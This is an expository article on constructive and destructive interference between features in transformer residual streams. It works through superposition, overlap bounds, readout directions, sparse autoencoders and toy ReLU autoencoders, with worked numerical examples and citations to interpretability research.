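# Constructive and destructive interference between features in transformer residual streams

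## How features share the residual stream

Interference between features occurs in neural networks that store several pieces of information in one vector of numbers. Such a network records a property of its input, such as a text being in French, by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the vector. When the directions for two properties are not at right angles, a measurement of one also picks up part of the other. This can increase the measured value (constructive interference) or decrease it (destructive interference). Most research on the effect concerns transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer's later layers have to measure along these directions, as does anyone who wants to work out what the transformer represents or change it.

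### One running sum per token

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, the embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small networks of artificial neurons) process each token's vector on its own. Neither type replaces the vector. Layer l computes an output F_l from it and adds that output back:

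x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)

At any depth, the vector is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and describes each layer as reading from it by multiplying it by a weight matrix and writing to it by adding. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

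The sum is exact, but the algebra of interference based on it describes only one token at one depth. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on transformer architecture, points out that if someone adds a vector v at one layer, the stream ten layers later is not the old stream plus v, because every layer in between applies nonlinear functions to a different input and returns a different output. How well the algebra predicts interference at later layers is an empirical question.

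Some current models do not keep a single vector. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that carry several parallel streams per token. Each layer reads a weighted mix of the streams and writes its output back to them using a second set of weights. The designers keep both sets of weights non-negative expressly to avoid signals cancelling. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined the smaller of these models, which has four streams of 4,096 dimensions, and found that a typical layer effectively uses about two of them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another variant, which replaces the plain sum with a weighted sum of earlier outputs, using weights that the model computes afresh for each token. A layer in these designs still receives one vector of the ordinary width, so the formulas below apply to that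 vector. The experimental findings may not carry over as easily, because most interpretability techniques assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes.

### The normalised copy

A layer does not usually compute on the stream as it stands. In the standard arrangement, Pre-LN, each attention or MLP layer first makes a normalised copy and works on that, while the stream itself continues unscaled. Two formulas are common. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. For a vector h with m entries,

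RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √((h_1² + … + h_m²)/m)

where γ holds the learned scales and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Before γ comes in, the result always has length √m. The layer gets the direction of h but not its length.

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, show that under Pre-LN the residual stream vectors can grow exponentially with depth, even when training penalises large weights. As the stream grows, a feature that an early layer wrote can keep its full size but make up a smaller and smaller share of the normalised copies that later layers receive. Kan and colleagues also prove that in models that normalise each layer's output as well, such as Gemma 3 and Olmo 2, the average size of the vectors' entries grows at most linearly with depth.

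### Signal and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture of features as directions that most later work adopts. Let m be the width of the stream and d the number of features. Feature j has a direction w_j, a list of m numbers, and on any given token it has a value f_j, which is zero when the property is absent. The linear representation hypothesis holds that the vector is, to a good approximation, the sum

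h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d

The features can be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from their values to the vector is linear. A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis, but there are exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

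The simplest way to recover the value of feature i is to take the inner product of h with w_i, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. Substituting the sum for h splits this readout in two:

w_i·h = |w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j

The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference. Only features active on the token contribute to the interference, each in proportion to its value and to the overlap between its direction and w_i.

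The inner product of two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. If this cosine is 0.3, and the first feature has value 2 and the second has value 1, the readout of the first is 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3. With a cosine of −0.3, it is 1.7. The overlap distorts the weaker feature more, relative to its value. Its readout is 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, an error of 60 percent, compared with 15 percent for the stronger feature.

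Normalisation multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, so it changes neither the sign of the interference nor its size relative to the signal. The learned scales γ do alter the angles, but this is equivalent to changing the readout direction. Normalisation can still narrow the gap between constructive and destructive readouts, because h is longer when the interference is constructive and the readout is then divided by a larger number. In a two-dimensional stream with only these two features, RMSNorm with γ set to one would change the readouts from 2.3 and 1.7 to 1.31 and 1.23. In a real stream, many other features contribute to the length of h, so this effect is presumably slight.

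### Four cases

Whether interference helps a readout depends on where the signal falls without it and on what comes after the readout, so the sign of the interference is not enough to tell. For example, take a feature with direction w_1 and value 2. If w_1 has length one, the signal alone is 2, and an interference of +0.3 causes an error by raising the readout to 2.3. But training can produce other lengths. If |w_1|² is 0.85, the signal alone is 1.7, and the same interference brings the readout to exactly 2. If |w_1|² is 1.15, the signal alone is 2.3, and an interference of −0.3 corrects it.

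Three of the four cases in the table come from a small network that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. The network compresses a list of the words in a passage into a short vector and then reconstructs which words were there, so each word is a feature with a value of one or zero. The fourth case, from Shi and colleagues, is a miniature code with two features in a single dimension, one along +1 and the other along −1.

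| | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Constructive** | "December" raises the readout of "Christmas" in a passage with both words | Words to do with the Beatles raise the readout of "Beatles" in a passage without the name |
| **Destructive** | In a passage with all twelve months but no "Christmas", negative contributions from some months cancel positive ones from others | Both features of the miniature code are active, h is zero, and both read as absent |

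Two of these cases stretch the definition a little because the feature is absent, so the interference has no signal to reinforce or oppose. "Constructive" there means a push towards the value the feature would have if it were present. This push does damage only if it remains after later operations, and in this network a negative bias and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) remove most of it.

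The literature uses these terms more loosely. Prieto and colleagues call interference "constructive" when it improves the reconstruction, which merges the two distinctions. In their network, it is easy to check whether interference helps, because the correct value of every feature is known. Those values are unknown in a language model, so researchers have to remove a given piece of interference and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

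### How far the comparison with waves goes

The terms "constructive interference" and "destructive interference" come from physics, and one formula is the same in both fields. If the stream contains only two features, with activations f_1 and f_2 along unit directions at an angle θ, its squared length is f_1² + f_2² + 2 f_1 f_2 cos θ. The intensity of two overlapping waves with amplitudes f_1 and f_2 is given by the same expression, with θ as their phase difference.

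The rest of the analogy with waves is weaker. Nothing in the residual stream oscillates. Waves form bright and dark bands because the phase difference between them changes from place to place, whereas the angle between two feature directions is fixed once training ends and only the features' values change with the text. Waves that cancel at a detector also leave nothing to detect, but two overlapping directions usually lose no information. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, a readout along (w_1 − 0.3 w_2)/0.91 recovers the first feature's value of 2 exactly, because that direction is perpendicular to w_2. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can keep every feature free of interference from all the others.

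### Overlapping features and overlapping writers

Researchers also use the term "interference" when several transformer components write to the same direction. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads pick up facts about the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Others respond to the word "country" and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain. MLP layers also promote countries. Most of these components could not do the task alone. Italy becomes the top prediction because all of them promote it, which Chughtai and colleagues call constructive interference on the correct answer.

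In the notation above, these contributions all add to a single f_i. If one head writes 1.5 w_1 and another writes 0.5 w_1, then f_1 is 2. They would add in the same way if all feature directions were perpendicular. Interference between features comes from the terms with j ≠ i, for given feature values. It is clearest to use "interference" alone only for the effect of those terms, and to say that components reinforce or cancel each other's writes. The two can't be distinguished from the readout alone. A readout of 2.3 may be a value of 2 plus 0.3 of interference, or a value of 2.3 to which a third head contributed 0.3.

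### Superposition, and what a mixed neuron does not prove

At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so a model that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder recovers all the features' values to a stated accuracy. The first condition does not guarantee the second, because directions can be crowded together until the values cannot be recovered. Superposition also does not follow from the linear representation hypothesis, which is only that features are directions, with no specified number or angles. In their superposition hypothesis, Elhage and colleagues add that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions, which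 works because few features are active at once.

The behaviour of neurons, the individual entries of an activation vector, first suggested superposition. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would explain this, but so would a rotation. For example, two features might lie along the two axes of a plane, so that each neuron carries one of them. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the features have values 2 and 1, the neurons now have values 0.71 and 2.12, and each responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the readouts are still exactly 2 and 1, with no interference and therefore no superposition.

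Individual coordinates of the residual stream normally respond to several features. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with identical behaviour, so features have no reason to line up with individual coordinates. In an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features a reason to line up with neurons. Even there, a neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which neurons came to do this although the layer had enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Arguing for superposition requires measuring the angles between feature directions and testing that the features' values can be recovered.

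The feature directions in a trained transformer are unknown, and researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This two-layer network learns many directions and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them, with a training penalty that keeps most weights at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token, and their weighted sums explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

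Steering uses such directions to edit h while the model runs, most simply by adding αw_i for some scalar α. This raises the readout of feature i by α|w_i|² and changes the readout of every other feature j by α(w_i·w_j), whether or not feature j is related to the text.

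## How much overlap is unavoidable

When a residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, a short calculation gives the smallest possible total overlap between the features' directions. How much harm this overlap does depends on which features are active together and on how later components read them.

### The minimum total overlap

The d feature directions, each scaled to length one, form the columns of a matrix W with m rows. The Gram matrix G = WᵀW contains every overlap, with w_i·w_j in row i and column j. Its d diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to d. A matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain directions) always have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues of G also sum to d. None of them is negative, and at most m are positive, because W has only m rows and G therefore has rank at most m.

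The squares of all the entries of G add up to the same number as the squares of its eigenvalues. If m numbers add up to d, their squares have the smallest sum when every number is d/m, and that sum is d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps between different features:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d−m)/m

Mathematicians call an arrangement that reaches this minimum a unit-norm tight frame. There are d(d−1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average one, so

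max |w_i·w_j| ≥ √((d−m)/(m(d−1)))

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in a paper on signals. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives a family of such bounds from the Gram matrix. Three directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, reach both minimums, since every pair has an overlap of −0.5. Five directions in a regular pentagon reach the minimum total, 7.5, but not the Welch bound, because their worst pairs have an overlap of −0.81 and the bound is 0.61 in absolute value.

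In a stream with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features, the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least 983,040. That is 15 per feature, compared with 1 for a feature's overlap with itself. This total is spread over about 4.3 billion ordered pairs, so the Welch bound is 0.0151, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. Adding more features would hardly raise the bound, because it always stays below one over the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 0.0156 here. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of exactly 1/√4,096, but their largest overlaps are several times higher.

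### A hundred active features

Suppose that 100 features are active, all with value 1, and that every pair has an overlap of either +0.0151 or −0.0151. The readout of one feature is its signal of 1 plus 99 small interference terms. If the signs of these terms are random, most of them cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of their number, which gives √99 × 0.0151 ≈ 0.15. With the typical overlap of random directions, it is 0.16. If all 99 terms have the same sign, their total has a magnitude of 1.5, so the readout is 2.5 if the interference is constructive and −0.5 if it is destructive.

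| Other active features | Typical interference, random signs | Interference, all signs equal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 99 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 999 | 0.48 | 15 |

If their contributions all have the same sign, 67 other active features are enough for the interference to exceed the signal. If the signs are random, it takes about 4,400 for the typical interference to match it. A single pair with ten times the minimum overlap adds only 0.15. Coordination among the active features therefore matters more than the size of any one overlap. A list of the largest cosines in a model is a poor guide to its interference, which also depends on which features tend to be active together and whether their contributions have the same sign. Features do not occur independently in real text, so random signs are a convenient baseline and not a prediction.

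### Reading along a different direction

These figures hold for a tied readout, which measures each feature i along its own direction w_i. A later layer can use a different direction v_i. Feature j then contributes (v_i·w_j) f_j to the readout of feature i, so interference depends on VᵀW instead of WᵀW.

Shi and colleagues compare the tied and optimised readouts for uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance σ², with nothing else in the stream. The expected squared error, summed over all the features, is at least σ²d(d−m)/m for a tied readout and at least σ²(d−m) for the best possible V. The second bound is above zero because a perfect readout would need VᵀW to be the d×d identity matrix, and VᵀW has rank at most m. A tight frame reaches both minimums, so its tied readout has d/m times the error of the optimised one, which is 16 times in the example.

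This gain comes from shrinking the output, not from choosing better directions. At a tight frame, the optimal v_i is w_i multiplied by m/d, which points the same way and returns a sixteenth of the feature's value. Per feature, the error is 15σ² for the tied readout and 0.94σ² for the optimised one, compared with σ² for a readout that always returns zero. Shrinking the output lowers the total error because the sum covers all 65,536 readouts, and most of them belong to inactive features, where any nonzero output is an error. The ratio of signal to interference stays the same.

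Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, rule out this shrinking by requiring v_i·w_i = 1, so that every readout returns its own feature at full strength. They prove that the squared interference weights (v_i·w_j)² then add up to at least d(d−m)/m, the original minimum, for any linear readout V. Optimising V separately can still bring the total closer to that minimum when the feature directions are unevenly spread.

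Borobia and colleagues also tested how close trained networks come to the minimum interference. They took 40 published matrices, 24 from SAEs and 16 from MLP layers, and calculated the interference under the best full-strength readout. All 40 were above the minimum, by 0.6 to 20 percent. Random matrices of the same shapes were at most 0.05 percent above it, so nearly minimal overlap is not evidence of an efficient arrangement. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.7 percent of the minimum, which suggests that the excess comes from what the model has learned and not from fitting an SAE.

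The direction used to write a feature can differ greatly from the direction used to read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors c_i. They write feature i along v_i = c_i + λa and read it along w_i = c_i + λb, where a and b are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the c_i. For λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and each readout direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the feature it measures. The readouts are still accurate if the c_i are close enough to perpendicular, because each v_i is almost perpendicular to every other w_j. They also show that such arrangements require long vectors. If all the v_i and w_i have lengths near one, accurate readouts are possible only if each v_i points nearly along w_i and different features are nearly perpendicular.

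### The choice of inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) questions whether the ordinary angle between two feature directions is meaningful. In its last step, a language model gives each token y a probability proportional to exp(h·u_y), where h is the final vector for the text and u_y is the token's output vector. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final vector by the inverse transpose of A generally changes the angles between output vectors, but it leaves all the inner products h·u_y, and therefore all the probabilities, the same. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions.

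For example, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a readout along each. The matrix that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) changes the directions to (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the corresponding readouts become (1, −1) and (0, 1). The cosine between the features rises from 0 to 0.71, but each readout still returns its own feature's value without interference.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as with English versus French and male versus female. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two such concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that the two concepts are unrelated across words drawn evenly from the vocabulary, so learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This still leaves one free number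 per dimension. They set each of these to one for convenience, which gives the inner product uᵀ Cov⁻¹ u′, where Cov is the covariance matrix of the output vectors.

In experiments on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they report that this inner product respects the structure of meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a later critique, objects that the perpendicularity they observe appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence anyway, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by less than 0.02.

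The argument about training doesn't depend on those experiments, but it has limits. Inside the stream, RMSNorm divides by the ordinary length of the vector. A rotation preserves that length and a general matrix A does not, so ordinary angles have some meaning there. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we treat all representations related by a matrix A as the same, we cannot use WᵀW to measure interference, because A changes it. A does not change VᵀW, since the readouts change along with the features, so the minimum that Borobia and colleagues prove for full-strength readouts holds whichever inner product we choose.

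### How wide the stream has to be

The minimum total overlap does not determine how many features can be active at once before the readouts fail. Garg and colleagues consider d features, of which up to k are active at once with values between −1 and 1. They prove that, for a fixed error ε, a width proportional to k² log d is enough for one fixed linear readout to recover every feature to within ε, whichever features are active. Because this width depends only on the logarithm of d, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, whereas doubling k roughly quadruples the width.

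The proof uses random directions and makes the stream wide enough to keep every overlap below ε/k. The contributions then add up to less than ε even if they all have the same sign. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other linear scheme does much better, because the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(d/k). If the stream is narrower, there is some readout with at least 2k features that each interfere by more than ε/k. At least k of them must have the same sign, and an input with only k of those features active pushes the error above ε. The k² therefore comes from the fully aligned case in the table.

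Adding a bias followed by a ReLU does not remove the k². Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a readout that only has to detect whether a feature is present, as long as k is below √d. The bound for recovering values holds under a narrower condition, ε > √5 k^{3/2}/√d. With 65,536 features and an error of 0.5, that condition is met only for k up to 14, so the value-recovery bound does not apply directly to the example with 100 active features.

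Typical inputs need far fewer dimensions than it takes to cover every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features independently of their directions, draws the directions at random, and allows a small probability δ that some readout is off by more than ε. Without noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) is then enough for k active features out of d, which grows with k rather than k². For 65,536 features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1 percent, this is about 1,300 dimensions for 10 active features and 13,100 for 100. With the same settings, the construction that covers every combination takes about 21,400 and 2.1 million. The last figure is useless in practice, since 65,536 dimensions would give each feature its own.

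By Vompa's formula, a stream of 4,096 dimensions can safely hold 31 active features. The formula is cautious, but 100 active features would cause trouble even with random signs. The typical interference of 0.15 also affects the readouts of the 65,436 inactive features. If it follows a bell curve, about 30 of those readouts exceed 0.5 by chance, making their features look active. Trained directions may do worse than random ones. Borobia and colleagues calculated the number of active features at which at least one feature is certain to have no thresholded linear readout that works for all feature values. All 40 trained matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random matrices of the same shape.

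A more elaborate decoder can avoid the k² even in the worst case. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the vector h exactly, sparse optimisation picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A width proportional to k log(d/k) is enough to recover every combination of k features without error, provided that the decoder knows W, h is free of noise, and W approximately preserves the length of every vector with few nonzero entries. Suitable random matrices have this last property, but well-spread directions may not. As Shi and colleagues point out, the three directions at 120 degrees add up to zero. If all three features are active with equal values, h is the same as when none is, and no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

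The saving comes from fitting all the features jointly, with a new fit for each input, whereas a fixed linear readout measures each feature separately and in the same way for every input. A transformer layer starts with fixed linear readouts of the stream. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders that do the more powerful joint fitting, but the proof doesn't show whether trained transformers do.

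### Superposition and scaling laws

If interference limits what a model can represent, wider models should make smaller errors. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this partly explains neural scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss (its average prediction error) falls as a power of its size. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of features. They varied the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights or, with its sign reversed, keeps them from shrinking.

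With little superposition, the networks dropped the rarer features. Most of the loss came from these, so how it fell with the width m depended on how common they were. With strong superposition, the networks represented all the features, and the loss came from their overlaps. The loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, as the mean squared overlap does. It fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest.

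Liu and colleagues also studied four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. The vectors' mean squared overlap was again close to 1/m. They fitted the models' losses with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^a, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on Chinchilla, a family of models that Google DeepMind used to study scaling. Both exponents are near the predicted value of 1, but below it by more than the stated margins.

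The match does not show that interference causes the scaling. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so finding this value in a trained model reveals little about what limits its performance. The measured vectors represent output tokens, and the features inside the stream may be arranged differently. Wider models also tend to be deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss should come from the processing in the layers, and they have to assume that this part shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention a rival theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition. In that theory, many parts of a network do the same task with independent noise, and a wider network averages out more of the noise. Shi and colleagues suggest a more direct test, changing the width or the statistics of the features and checking whether the measured interference predicts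 the change in loss.

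## How toy networks filter out interference

Some feature directions must overlap when features outnumber dimensions, but a network can remove much of the resulting interference with a function that sets small or negative readouts to zero. The evidence for this comes mainly from toy networks trained on made-up features. *Toy Models of Superposition* introduced the standard picture using one of these, a small autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it).

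### The ReLU autoencoder

The network of Elhage and colleagues compresses d feature values into a vector h = Wf with m entries, and reconstructs each value as

f̂_i = ReLU(w_i·h + b_i)

The readout is tied, and the bias b_i is a learned constant. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

L = Σ_i I_i (f_i − f̂_i)²

The importance I_i is a fixed weight that stands for how much a feature would help a real model's predictions. On each input, every feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. A smaller p means sparser features.

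A toy network with two dimensions and five features of different importance stores more features when each is active less often. When all the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is active with probability 0.2, it stores four features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair. At a probability of 0.1, it stores all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU keeps only the most important features, one per dimension, however sparse they are.

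The two versions differ in what overlap costs. Without the ReLU, and with bell-curve inputs, the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i·w_j)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises with any overlap, positive or negative. Storing more than m features never pays. With the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by how many features are active. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the loss is

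I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(w_i·w_j + b_j)²

Each overlap now passes through a ReLU before it counts, so a negative overlap costs nothing as long as the bias is not positive.

Later work narrowed the definition of superposition introduced with this network. Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation is in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. Taken literally, this definition also covers a network that stores two of five features perfectly and drops the rest. The definition by Prieto and colleagues excludes this case because the two stored directions do not overlap.

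### Removing interference with a ReLU and a bias

When a single feature is active, the network has to keep the other d − 1 readouts at zero. The ReLU does this for every feature whose direction is at 90 degrees or more to the active one. By a standard result in geometry, at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlap, and m mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite directions reach that number. With more features than that, some of the interference on inactive features has to be positive, and the network also needs the bias to filter it out.

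The pentagon is the simplest example. It has five feature directions in a plane, where at most four can avoid positive overlap. Suppose the directions have length one and only one feature is active, with value 1. Its readout is 1, its two neighbours' readouts are 0.31, and the other two features' readouts are −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readouts, but it also lowers the active feature's readout to 0.69.

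Longer directions can offset this loss at only one feature value. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature with value 1 gives an output of 1 again, and its neighbours' outputs are zero. A feature with value 0.5 gives an output of 0.28, and any value below 0.31 gives zero. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained learned a slight negative bias and longer directions to compensate.

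The ReLU can filter out interference on inactive features, whose correct readout is zero, but it can't repair the readout of an active feature. A readout of 0.7 might come from a feature value of 0.7 without interference or a value of 1 with destructive interference of −0.3, and the ReLU outputs 0.7 in both cases.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues calculate how much the filter helps in their small code with two features in one dimension. The weights are w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1, so h = f_1 − f_2. The features are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), with no bias.

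| Active features | h | Readouts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

Both features are active with probability p², so the expected error from sharing is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and reading the other as zero has an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because a network that drops a feature can use its bias to predict the feature's average value instead of zero. That reduces the error to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below one third.

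Without the ReLU, each feature would interfere with the other's readout whenever it was active, and the error would be 2p, which is worse than dropping one feature. No linear readout of h can explain more than half the variance of either feature, because h contains f_1 and −f_2 in equal amounts and the two vary independently with the same variance. The ReLU readout explains a share R² = 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that a nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly.

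### Three features in a plane

Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise dot products of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the readouts before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, so the output is exactly right however large t is. If two features are active, both with value 1, each has an output of 0.5. If their values are 1 and 0.4 instead, the stronger feature's output is 0.8, and the weaker one's readout of −0.1 becomes zero. When all three are active with equal values, they cancel, and Shi and colleagues note that the error grows without limit as the common value increases.

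A network could also put two of the three features in an opposite pair and give the third its own dimension. If active features always have value 1, the triangle's expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, compared with 2p² for the pair, so the triangle is better when p is below one third. The pair is better for rare features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, where the errors are about 0.375p² for the triangle and 0.333p² for the pair. These figures assume directions of length one and no bias, but they show that the best arrangement depends on both how often features are active and how their values are distributed.

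### Feature dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of the space a feature has to itself by its dimensionality:

D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has D_i = 1. Positive or negative overlap with other features lowers the value. Features that the network drops count as zero. For directions of length one, D_i is one divided by the sum of the squared overlaps, including the feature's overlap of 1 with itself.

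| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Sum of squares | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 1 + 2/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 1 + 3/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 5/2 | 2/5 |

In every row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. This holds for any unit-norm tight frame, the kind of arrangement that minimizes total overlap. In general, the features' dimensionalities add up to at most m.

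To see which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied the sparsity. The networks stored more features as sparsity increased, but over a wide range of sparsity the average stayed close to half a dimension per feature, the value for opposite pairs. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at the four values in the table and at 3/8, the value for eight features arranged in three dimensions as a square antiprism, or twisted cube.

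These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of electric charges on a sphere. The networks also combined shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and a pair of opposite vectors perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle then has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, instead of 3/5 for all five.

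Differences between features distort the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four directions moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry is specific to their toy network, and expected the geometry to carry over to real models less reliably than superposition itself.

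### When sharing a dimension pays

Elhage and colleagues mapped when a network drops a feature, stores it in superposition or gives it its own dimension. For two features in one dimension, they varied the probability p that a feature is active from 0.01 to 1, and the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. When both features were usually active, the network gave the dimension to the more important one and dropped the other. When both were rare and similarly important, it stored them in opposite directions along the dimension. Calculating the loss for each of these three solutions produced a similar map, with sudden switches where a different solution has the lowest loss.

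The map is incomplete. Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for the same network without a bias, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He found that some of the changes are gradual, and that a fourth solution exists when both features are important and usually active. In that solution, the two weights have the same sign and a magnitude of about 0.71, so each readout is the average of the two values.

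Averaging two uncorrelated features is constructive interference, and it lowers the error. If both features are always active, averaging them gives an expected error of 0.083, compared with 0.333 for dropping one. This advantage depends on the model having no bias, since a bias would let it predict the dropped feature's average value of 0.5, which also gives an error of 0.083.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived an exact condition for sharing in a different toy network. They call the dimensionality D_i a feature's capacity and treat it as a budget of m dimensions that training divides among the features. Their network does not reconstruct its input. It has to calculate the single number Σ v_i f_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, using m neurons that each square a weighted sum of the features. For independent features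 with mean zero and variance one, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of f_i⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. The second sum comes from products f_i f_j that appear in the network's output but not in the correct answer. A high κ makes these errors matter less relative to errors in the features' own squares.

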